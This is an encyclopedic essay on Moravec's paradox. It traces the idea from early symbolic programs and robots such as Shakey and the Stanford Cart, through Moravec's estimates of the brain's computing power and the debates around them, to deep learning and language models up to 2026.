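# Moravec's paradox: its origin in Mind Children and its later fate

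## What Moravec observed in 1988, and who else said it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers reach adult level on reasoning tasks, such as playing checkers, far more easily than they match a small child at seeing and moving. Its best-known statement comes from Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), a book on the future of robots and human intelligence. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had earlier spent years getting a camera-equipped cart to cross a room. The observation seems paradoxical because people admire skill at checkers but take seeing and moving for granted. Moravec attributed the gap to evolution and to the amount of computing each skill needs.

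### Programs that reasoned, robots that could not find a block

Artificial intelligence had its first successes with symbolic programs, which reason by applying explicit rules to symbols. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon presented in 1956, proved theorems of logic by looking for simpler statements from which a theorem would follow, then trying to prove those in the same way. Arthur Samuel wrote a program that played good checkers, and James Slagle wrote one that solved calculus problems. All three programs worked in closed domains, where the rules are fully specified and anyone can check the answer. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) judged that such programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen.

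Researchers chose these tasks partly for convenience. Rodney Brooks's *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) traces the choice to Alan Turing, who recommended in a 1948 report starting with games and cryptanalysis because they need little contact with the outside world. Turing also considered having a machine learn languages, but suspected that this would depend too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible.

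From about 1965, laboratories began connecting cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. A camera image reaches a computer as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness or colour of each point, and a good picture needs about a million. A chess position needs only sixty-four squares. Picking out a teacup or a screwdriver from a million numbers was so hard that the first programs did not attempt it. They handled only the blocks world, a simplified scene of plain, bright blocks on a dark tabletop. Moravec (1984) recalled in *Mobile Robots* that even there, programs could find and grab a block only sometimes, although they were larger and ran on more powerful computers than the programs that had handled geometry and calculus. The best took hours over a few blocks and many failed, and Moravec thought a six-month-old child did much better.

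Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970, was the most famous of the mobile robots. It rolled through a few specially prepared rooms, and its planning program, STRIPS, worked out how to reach a goal that someone had typed in. STRIPS described the world as a set of logical statements. Each action available to the robot had preconditions, which had to hold before the robot could perform it, and effects, the changes that the action brought about. In Shakey's most impressive task, a block sat on a platform that the robot could not climb, and the goal was to push it off. A simplified version of what the planner had to work with looks like this:

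| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Push the ramp to the platform | The robot is beside the ramp | The ramp stands against the platform and has left its old place |
| Drive up the ramp | The ramp stands against the platform; the robot is at its foot | The robot is on the platform |
| Push the block off | The robot and the block are both on the platform | The block is on the floor |

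The planner can work backward from the goal, which is to have the block on the floor. Pushing the block off the platform would achieve that, but the robot is not on the platform, so getting there becomes a new goal. Driving up the ramp would get it there, but only if a ramp is in position, so the planner adds the step of pushing the ramp into place. The plan is these steps in reverse order. The planner finds it using only a handful of statements and no images.

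Shakey was slow mainly because of its vision program, which took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. The robot carried out the ramp task only piecemeal. Its surroundings were set up to make vision easier. According to Brooks, the walls were one colour and carefully lit, dark rubber baseboards marked where they met the floor, and each block had a different colour on each face so that its edges stood out. But the hour is a poor measure of how hard vision is, because Shakey's designers cared mostly about logic. Moravec says that they left control and vision largely to staff engineers and undergraduates, and that the vision code was inefficient.

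The Stanford Cart is better evidence on this point, since Moravec and his colleagues at Stanford University put their effort into perception from the start. The Cart was a remote-controlled vehicle with a television camera, and a large mainframe did its computing. It managed easy jobs tolerably, and could follow a white line without stopping or drive along a road in bursts of up to ten metres with pauses of 15 seconds. To cross a cluttered space, the program compared several pictures to locate obstacles in three dimensions, planned a path around them, drove the Cart one metre, and began again, with about 15 minutes of computing before each step. Twenty such steps took the Cart across a large room in about five hours, which was also how long its batteries lasted. *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1990) reports that the system drove several 20-metre courses successfully, with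 three or four swerves in each, and failed in other trials "in revealing ways". In one failure, the shadows moved with the sun over a run of several hours, and the program, which assumed the scene was still, lost track of where the Cart was.

Progress after that was slow. Moravec (1984) reported in *Robots That Rove* that Neptune, a successor built at Carnegie Mellon, could cross a room in under an hour.

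### What Mind Children says, and what people took from it

Moravec writes on pages 15 and 16 of *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to get them to match a one-year-old in perception and mobility. He calls deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on a much older and mostly unconscious store of sensorimotor knowledge, which is knowledge of how to perceive the physical world and to move or handle things in it. He adds that abstract thought is not all that difficult in itself and only seems so when people do it.

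People have since used Moravec's name for at least three claims, which need separate evidence. The *1988 observation* is only the first of the quoted sentences, that adult-level test-taking and checkers are comparatively easy for computers, while a one-year-old's perception and mobility are very hard. The *computation claim* is stronger. It holds that reasoning takes little computation and sensorimotor skill takes a great deal. This is a claim about the tasks themselves, so its truth doesn't depend on what programmers had achieved by 1988. The *general slogan* is the popular version, that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa.

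Moravec supports the 1988 observation throughout his writings, mostly because of the robots described above. He gave his neatest illustration three years after the book. By then, Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, among the top hundred players in the world, if somebody typed in the moves. But the only machine robotics could offer for finding and moving ordinary chess pieces on a board was complex and unreliable.

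Moravec also held that perception and movement require more computation than reasoning. In *The Universal Robot* he wrote that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". He estimated roughly that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of rational thought such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable in perception and the control of movement. As an example of the gap in arithmetic, William Shanks took several years in the nineteenth century to calculate 707 digits of pi by hand, and those after the 527th were wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits within a few months. Moravec's later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* compares tasks on computers running at one MIPS, or a million instructions per second. On these machines, serious image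 analysis took hours, while programs for inference and games reached modest human levels.

These comparisons show how much computation the programs of the time used, which is not enough to establish the claim. A vision program may be slow because vision requires a lot of computation or because nobody has yet found a good method. Some reasoning programs also needed a lot of computation. The chess machine Deep Thought relied on special-purpose chips to search enormous numbers of moves, and Brooks attributes the progress of computer chess as a whole to faster hardware. Moravec's figures are consistent with a large difference in the computation the two kinds of skill require, but they do not show that strong chess play, let alone reasoning in general, requires little.

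Moravec's texts offer hardly any support for the general slogan. He grouped common-sense knowledge and "intuitive and visual problem solving" with perception, as abilities a million times beyond the computers of 1991. His example was a medical diagnosis program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Diagnosis is hard for people, and he did not think it was easy for machines. They did well only at the narrow part of it that someone had already turned into clean symbols.

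### A shared idea, and a disputed one

Newell (1983), one of the founders of the field, was already calling the contrast a myth in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*. He attributed it to the way researchers had divided up the work. Between about 1955 and 1965, he wrote, people who described intelligence with continuous quantities, mostly engineers and cyberneticians, studied the recognition of letters, speech and pictures. People who described it with symbols studied games, proofs and puzzles, and called their field artificial intelligence. This second group thought recognition looked shallow next to problem-solving. The division led to the belief that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate, while the abilities people share with other animals were very hard. On that view, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was an add-on.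 By 1971 the separation had become institutional, and the main international conference on artificial intelligence had decided to refuse papers on pure pattern recognition.

This account explains where a belief came from, but a belief with a tribal origin can still be true. Newell was also a party to the quarrel, as co-author of the Logic Theorist. Still, his chapter offers better evidence against the belief than the word "myth". In the late 1960s many researchers expected theorem provers to become the core of any general reasoning system. Within a few years it was clear that the provers could handle only trivial tasks, because the number of possible inferences exploded, and real mathematics seemed as far away as ever. Newell adds that the early programs each performed one well-defined difficult task and could not do the wide range of supposedly trivial ones that make up common sense. So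 the claim that reasoning is easy for machines was overstated even at the time, unless "reasoning" means reasoning in closed domains. Moravec's 1988 sentence stays within that limit because it refers to intelligence tests and checkers, but his 1991 sentence about reasoning "in an absolute sense" goes beyond it.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky described how he, Seymour Papert and their students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent several years on the hundreds of small programs that a robot needed to build with children's blocks. They found that everyday problems were often more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People notice the simple mental processes that go wrong and overlook the complex ones that run smoothly. This explains why the paradox is surprising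 without any claim about how much computation a task needs. If people cannot observe how they see, engineers cannot judge how hard vision is to program from how easy it feels.

Brooks, also at MIT, turned the idea into a programme for building robots. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002) he remarked that early researchers had equated intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging". He argued for a different order of work, based on how long evolution had spent on each ability. "Intelligence without Representation", which he drafted in 1987 and published in 1991, gives the dates. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and photosynthetic plants a billion years later. The first fish and vertebrates came about 550 million years ago, insects 450 million, reptiles 370 million and mammals 250 million. Primates followed 120 million years ago, the immediate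 predecessors of the great apes 18 million, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Palaeontologists would now change several of these dates, and they consider primates much younger, but the proportions remain similar. Brooks concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can move about, sense its surroundings and stay alive in them, since evolution needed so little time to add them.

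The inference that abilities which took longer to evolve are harder to engineer is loose. Evolution can be slow for reasons unrelated to the engineer's problem, and Brooks warned that animals are patched together from earlier working systems, so their solutions may be far from optimal. The robots he built on the strength of this inference, beginning in the mid-1980s, each had a stack of simple layers, and every layer connected sensing directly to action. In his first robot, Allen, the bottom layer used sonar to avoid obstacles, a second made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it had detected. Higher layers could override lower ones, but if a higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles. It had no central map of the world and no planner like Shakey's. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Anna Jordanous, 2020) quotes an interview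 that describes building up layers as "a very approximate hand waving model of evolution".

These machines bear on the question of how much computing perception needs. Brooks agreed that in Shakey, the Cart and a similar French robot, Hilare, perception and building world models had consumed much of the computing time, and planning relatively little. But he blamed the models. If a robot does not need a complete three-dimensional description of the room before it moves, much of that computing is unnecessary. He pointed to a 1980s military project in which a vehicle had to follow a paved road. The first programs tried to reconstruct the road in three dimensions and got badly wrong results. Two teams then wrote programs that found the road region in the picture and steered to stay on it, and these worked. So the method accounted for some of the computing that early robot vision used. It is hard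 to tell how much, because following a road and avoiding walls are modest skills compared with a one-year-old's.

Other researchers doubted that the approach could go much further. David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts eventually reaches a limit, because some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or become computationally simpler with them. Oren Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, objected to the use of robots. He proposed that researchers instead study complete agents inside operating systems and databases, where experiments cost less and take less special expertise. Both objections concern what to build next, and neither disputes that machines of the time saw and moved badly.

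The psychologist Steven Pinker popularised the general slogan. He wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples of the easy problems were a four-year-old's abilities: recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. Answering a question requires language, which Moravec's sentence about perception and mobility does not cover. Pinker also predicted from the slogan that machines might replace stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be secure in their jobs for decades.

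## Moravec's explanation from evolution and computing power

Moravec explained the gap by the history of the human brain. The argument appears in *Mind Children*, and Moravec set it out again in 1991. In steps, it goes like this:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, the ancestors of human beings lived or died by how well they could see and move.
2. Large parts of the brain therefore became efficiently organised for seeing and moving.
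3. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the parts of the brain that do it are still poorly organised for it.
4. People take seeing and moving for granted because everyone can do them. They find reasoning hard because they do it badly, and until computers came along nothing did it better.
5. So a machine needs far more computing power to match people at seeing and moving than to match them at reasoning.

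The last step, the claim about computation, does not follow from the others without a way to measure how much computing a brain does. Moravec's clearest illustration was arithmetic. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he estimated that a person doing sums by hand engages tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire the same brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, its owner would outperform the early computers a millionfold. Shanks's years of work on pi therefore show how badly the brain's wiring suits long calculations, not how much computing the digits require. This reasoning works for arithmetic because anyone can count the operations in a multiplication, but nobody can count the operations in reasoning in general.

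### Octopuses, crows and the value of moving about

Moravec was already drawing lessons from animals as a student. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) suggested that intelligence might be less difficult to build than people assumed, because evolution had produced it more than once. Most molluscs are slow or stationary shellfish, but octopuses and squid are molluscs with large brains and with eyes that evolved separately from those of vertebrates. Moravec described a Jacques Cousteau film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl, retreats to its lair several times, then wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. Crows can tell how many objects they see, up to seven, without counting, while people manage three or four.

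In his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980), he attributed the evolution of intelligence to movement. Plants and stationary animals have neither image-forming eyes nor complex nervous systems. Among the ancestors of human beings, brains grew little through the slow-moving amphibian and reptile stages and then much faster in the more mobile mammals. Birds and octopuses developed similarly but independently. The octopus is the most important case because its last common ancestor with people, by Moravec's estimate, was a worm-like creature with a few neurons that lived a billion years ago. He argued that a mobile animal benefits from general methods because it meets many different situations, while a stationary animal can live by a few specialised methods. He concluded that roving robots were on the direct path to human-level machines.

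The comparison covers only three lineages and cannot separate moving from what tends to go with it, such as hunting. It is also weak evidence of what engineers have to do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, made this point about a neighbouring passage on nerve nets in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He wrote that animal minds had to evolve, and that an engineer could build some designs that evolution could never reach.

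### From the retina to the whole brain

To put a number on the brain, Moravec needed a piece of it whose work a programmer could reproduce. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Besides sensing light, it picks out edges and movement and reports them to the brain through the million fibres of the optic nerve. Robot vision programs did the same job, so he could count their instructions. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation in full:

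- The retina makes about 1 million edge and motion detections per image and handles about 10 images a second, which comes to 10 million detections a second.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

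This was his third estimate, and each was about ten times the one before. In 1976 he compared the brain with the PDP-10, the mainframe in his laboratory. The PDP-10 would need 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surrounding area, to every point of a million-point picture. Moravec assumed that the human visual system applies a thousand such operations to each of ten images a second, which would make it 1.6 million times as fast as the PDP-10. He cut this to 100,000 because a program could skip some of the work. From a separate count of how often neurons and computer circuits can change state, he estimated that the whole brain was equivalent to about a million PDP-10s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) he gave this early figure as roughly 1 trillion operations a second.

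For *Mind Children* he switched to the retina and estimated 10 trillion operations a second. He used the same figure for the retina as in 1998, a billion, but multiplied it by only 10,000. Moravec says that in the book he scaled up by the number of neurons, and afterwards by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The choice matters a lot, since the neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give a multiplier of just 1,000 and an answer of 1 trillion.

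In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected to the method of extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain. He wrote that the retina is flat, highly optimised and repetitive, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. His own rough count, based on signals passing between columns of cortical cells, gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that the extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. Because the retina has to be thin and transparent, evolution may have packed computation into it unusually tightly, or may have had more freedom to improve the rest of the brain. He later called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation".

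More recent estimates vary widely, but the figure remains plausible. Joe Carlsmith considered four methods of estimation and consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). One method, based on the brain's mechanisms, gave 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion arithmetic operations a second, and Carlsmith thought 1,000 trillion was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance. He gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain.

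Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But nobody had measured that fraction. If it had been a thousandth, the same reasoning would have put the brain at 3 billion MIPS.

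Deep Blue also fits poorly with the computation claim. Its chess took as much computing power as 3,000 retinas, and 300 times what Moravec thought a robot needed to find objects in clutter. Other feats of reasoning took far less. In 1996 EQP, a theorem prover at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, a total of about 150 trillion instructions, which on Moravec's estimate is what a brain performs in a second and a half. The amount of computation reasoning needs evidently varies greatly with the problem and the method, and the retina calculation covers only perception.

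### Better machines or better ideas

In his 1976 essay, Moravec blamed AI's disappointing progress on a shortage of computing power. He wrote that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems and lacked only machines fast enough to run them. He compared the field to early aviation. Flight is very hard with a weak engine, but with enough power "a shingle will fly", and engineers learn aerodynamics by flying bad aeroplanes. Faster computers would likewise let researchers try rival methods and keep the ones that worked.

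McCarthy called the statement about brute-force solutions "simply false". He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the increase Moravec had asked for. He thought the computers of 1976, programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

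McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own figures. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in just under two days, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. Anyone with a brute-force method for vision could therefore have shown it working on a single picture by waiting for the program to finish.

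This argument shows that nobody had the right program, but it does not refute Moravec's case, because he also argued that fast machines help people find the right program.

A researcher who waits two days for each picture cannot test many ideas. The 1998 paper offers some evidence on this point from programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, these programs ran on 10-MIPS computers and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, the extra power made a different method practical, and programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

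Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had stalled. Computers became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but research budgets per machine shrank just as fast, so a typical AI program still had about 1 MIPS. After 1990 this rose, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to recognise speech and drive across country. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Moravec had picked fields, such as chess and image analysis, which everyone knew to be short of computing power. Many researchers had avoided those fields and worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster hardware might not help there. Moravec answered that intuition needs both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He also conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if computing power suddenly became abundant. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that the view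 that hardware was already sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because sounds and images alone deliver megabytes of data every second.

### What evolution can pass on

*Mind Children* says that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience. But whatever evolution passes on has to fit in the genome, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculated in *A critique of pure learning* that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would take 3.7 million billion bits. The genome has 3 billion letters and can hold about a gigabyte at most, roughly a million times too little. Moravec had noticed the same mismatch in 1998, and inferred that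 the human brain starts out as regular structures that learning then shapes.

Zador argued instead that the genome stores compact rules for wiring a brain, and that these rules are enough to make most animal behaviour innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt and a colt walks within hours of birth, which leaves little time to learn. Deer mice raised by mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

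Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether rules that small can encode a skill. They trained a neural network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, 322 times smaller, learned to generate those numbers from labels identifying each pair of neurons. A new network built from its output scored 94% before any training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for a random one. This advantage did not extend to recognising pictures of clothing. A small set of rules can therefore encode a specific ability, but a compression of a few hundredfold is far from the millionfold that a human brain would need.

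Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, put more weight on learning after birth. He argued that the brain's architecture and learning method come from evolution, and the rest from each person's experience. He also found the original argument incomplete, because a skill's age alone does not make it hard to copy. Communication is very old, but computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil therefore added a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication does not meet the second, since an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species does it badly, and reasoning is too new to meet the first.

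Erdil proposed a way to spot heavily selected skills without knowing their evolutionary history. Long selection tends to leave people similar in ability, so a skill in which the best are only slightly better than the average has probably been under heavy selection. People differ much more in mathematical research than in how efficiently their bodies use energy. He therefore predicted that AI would automate abstract parts of mathematics and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. As he acknowledged, the sign is useful but unreliable. People also perform alike at easy tasks, such as telling whether a light is on, which a machine can do with one sensor.

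Moravec argued that evolutionarily old skills are hard for machines because matching efficient brain tissue takes so many instructions. Erdil instead attributes the brain's advantage to better algorithms, since he judged that leading AI systems already had as much computing power as the brain and more data. If he is right, sensorimotor skill could be hard for machines even if it doesn't require an especially large amount of computation.

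The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, questioned the other half of the argument, that reasoning is a thin and separate layer. He speculated that reasoning, though it may be recent, builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and that a machine may be unable to acquire any abstract reasoning without that foundation. This is close to Moravec's own view that reasoning rests on sensorimotor knowledge. If reasoning does depend on this foundation, the 100,000 years measure only the addition of reasoning to an existing brain, not the work of building a reasoner from nothing. STRIPS could plan with little computation because people had already described the room in a few statements.

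### The hardware came, the robots did not

In 1976 Moravec expected a million dollars to buy human-equivalent hardware within ten years, which was far too early. His forecasts in *Mind Children* were more cautious. According to a passage in a 1999 mailing-list post by Brian Atkins, he predicted that a supercomputer costing $10 million would match the brain's computing power before 2010, and that a personal computer costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. Moravec later remembered the second forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. McCarthy, who reviewed the manuscript for Harvard University Press, called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" in his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), and asked for more frankness about wishful thinking elsewhere in the book.

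The book's hardware forecasts held up well. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that cost about $6 million and passed 10 trillion operations a second. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, called the prediction for $1,000 computers "remarkably accurate". Erdil's estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion operations a second, is close to the raw power of a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, though an H100 costs far more than $1,000.

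Moravec expected robots to follow the hardware in four generations. He gave the dates in 1991 and the computing power in 2000:

| Generation | Dates | Computing power | What the robots would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 5,000 MIPS, like a lizard | Carry out almost any simple chore by following a fixed program |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS, like a mouse | Adjust their behaviour through reward and punishment |
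| Third | 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS, like a monkey | Rehearse tasks in a simulation before acting |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS, like a human | Reason abstractly about the world they perceive |

Moravec expected first-generation robots to clean bathrooms, cook meals from fresh ingredients and weed lawns. Nobody was selling such a robot in 2010, and in 2026 Gwern still described robotics as confined to the factory. Individual techniques from the later generations, such as learning from reward and practising in simulation, did become standard in research, but without the working first generation that Moravec had expected them to build on. He had also expected conventional AI to perfect reasoning separately and to be combined with robots in the 2030s, when the robot's simulator would supply the everyday knowledge that reasoning programs lacked. Language models instead acquired much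 of that knowledge from text.

A shortage of computing power cannot be the main reason that the first two generations are late. Even if Moravec underestimated the brain and every figure in the table were a hundred times too low, as Sandberg's count would suggest, a mouse-like robot would need 10 trillion operations a second, less than a single H100 provides. Such an underestimate could explain a delay in the fourth generation.

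A better defence is that the estimate covers only the power to run a finished mind, and learning takes more computation. Erdil multiplied the brain's operations per second by the billion seconds in a person's first thirty years and got 10^23 to 10^25 operations. This is a rough human equivalent of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Moravec foresaw part of this in 1998, when he imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, that would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into each robot. But this requires the right kind of examples and a method that can learn from them, and he could not predict from his charts of falling computer prices when either would become available.

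## What deep learning and language models changed, 2012 to 2026

### Recognising photographs

For decades, recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of a skill easy for people and hard for machines. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, brought about the change.

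Earlier vision programs used features that programmers had designed, like the edge detectors whose instructions Moravec counted to estimate the retina's computing power. A deep network learns its features from labelled pictures. Its millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random. The first layer multiplies the brightness values in each small patch of the picture by some of the weights and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives a score to every possible label. The training program compares these scores with the label a person gave the picture, works out how a slight change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the first layer usually responds to edges and patches of colour, although nobody programmed it to, and later layers respond to textures, parts and whole objects.

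In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a deep neural network on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection that people had sorted into categories. They described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In that year's ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to. Their network missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly all computer vision research used deep networks.

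The scientific ideas behind deep learning were largely in place in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. Narayanan attributes the delay to hardware, because researchers began using graphics processors for AI only shortly before the breakthrough. This supports Moravec's view that a shortage of computing power held the field back. It also exposes a gap in McCarthy's reply that anyone with a working method could demonstrate it on one picture by waiting for a slow computer to finish. A one-MIPS computer with enough storage could have run the finished Toronto network on one picture within hours, but training the network would have taken thousands of years, because it required about 90 passes through the whole collection of pictures.

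After the 2012 result in image classification, the most common example of the slogan no longer applied. Most of Moravec's 1988 observation still held, because naming the main object in a photograph is only a small part of what a one-year-old does with its eyes.

### Common sense from text

Symbolic programs contained only the knowledge that people had typed in. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, using the same procedure of small corrections to its weights. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text itself contains the right answer. Knowledge of grammar helps prediction, and so does knowledge of what the text describes. A model can better predict how a story about a flat tyre continues if its weights reflect what people do with tyres.

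Models trained on enough text learned to write fluently and answer questions about ordinary life. Moravec illustrated missing common sense with a program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, a mistake that a language model of 2026 would not make. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning about space, time and people, with some trick questions. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on it. The SimpleBench team once stated on its website that they outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since struck out that claim. Nine people are a small sample, so the scores show only that models are near the human level on this test.

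Moravec had grouped common sense with perception, but language models learned a great deal of common sense without moving through the physical world.

### How much computation reasoning takes

Language models offer a new way to test the claim that reasoning takes little computation and sensorimotor skill a great deal. A useful comparison is Erdil's estimate that a person's first thirty years of learning take 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Erdil assumes that the brain has 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), that each synapse fires 1 to 100 times a second, and that each firing counts as roughly one arithmetic operation.

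The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 50 to 5,000 times Erdil's figure for a person. The newest models have probably used more, since Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers often disclose too little for a direct estimate, so Epoch AI has inferred some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. These estimates cannot help settle how much compute a given ability needs.

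The 2012 image network was trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, which even at full speed could have performed at most about 2 × 10^18 operations in that time. Training Grok 4 took at least 250 million times as many. In deep learning, then, object recognition came before general reasoning and took far less computation, which is the reverse of what the computation claim would suggest.

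Like the running times of early vision programs, these figures measure what particular methods use, not what a task requires, and a better method might need far less. Part of a model's training also goes toward breadth that no person has, such as learning dozens of languages along with law, chemistry and programming. Moravec's claim was about the computing power needed to run a skill, which for a language model is far less than the power needed to train it. Even so, the largest models run on several data-centre chips at once, each roughly as powerful as a brain by Erdil's estimate, though many users share those chips.

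The comparison does undermine the historical evidence that reasoning takes little computation. The theorem prover EQP needed so little computation because people had already stated its problem in symbols and supplied the rules. All of Moravec's examples of reasoning with little computation came from closed domains like this. In an open domain such as law or housework, a reasoner also has to work out which facts matter, and that takes common sense. Narayanan infers that reasoning was never easy for AI in general. No program has reasoned well in open domains with little computation, so the claim that reasoning needs little of it has no support in those domains.

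### Which tasks people choose to compare

Narayanan has a more basic objection, aimed at the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and the reverse. Nobody has ever tested it, he writes. A test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and look for a negative correlation. His examples fill a grid of four cells:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
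|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, picking hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as tic-tac-toe, which any programmer can handle, or tasks that are hard for both, such as reading undeciphered scripts, on which almost nobody is making progress. They do discuss soccer, which is easy for people but hard for AI, because people show that the skill is possible. They also discuss web search, which is hard for people but easy for AI, because it is so useful. Suppose there were 400 tasks, 100 of each of these four kinds. Whether a task was easy for people would then be unrelated to whether it was easy for AI. But someone who looked only at the tasks like soccer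 and web search would find a perfect negative correlation, entirely because the other 200 tasks had been left out.

This argument is strong against the slogan but weak against Moravec, because his 1988 observation compares a few particular skills and makes no claim about tasks in general. The Stanford Cart took five hours to cross a room, and counting other tasks would not change that. Moravec also thought that medical diagnosis was hard for both people and machines, which puts it in the same category as predicting stock prices.

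The choice of tasks also doesn't explain why any task is easy for people and hard for AI. If machines struggled with the same things as people, there would be no such tasks, yet vision was one for half a century. Moravec and Erdil both tried to explain this. Erdil's view is milder than the slogan. He holds that difficulty for people is at best a weak guide to difficulty for machines, but he argues against the idea that the two are unrelated.

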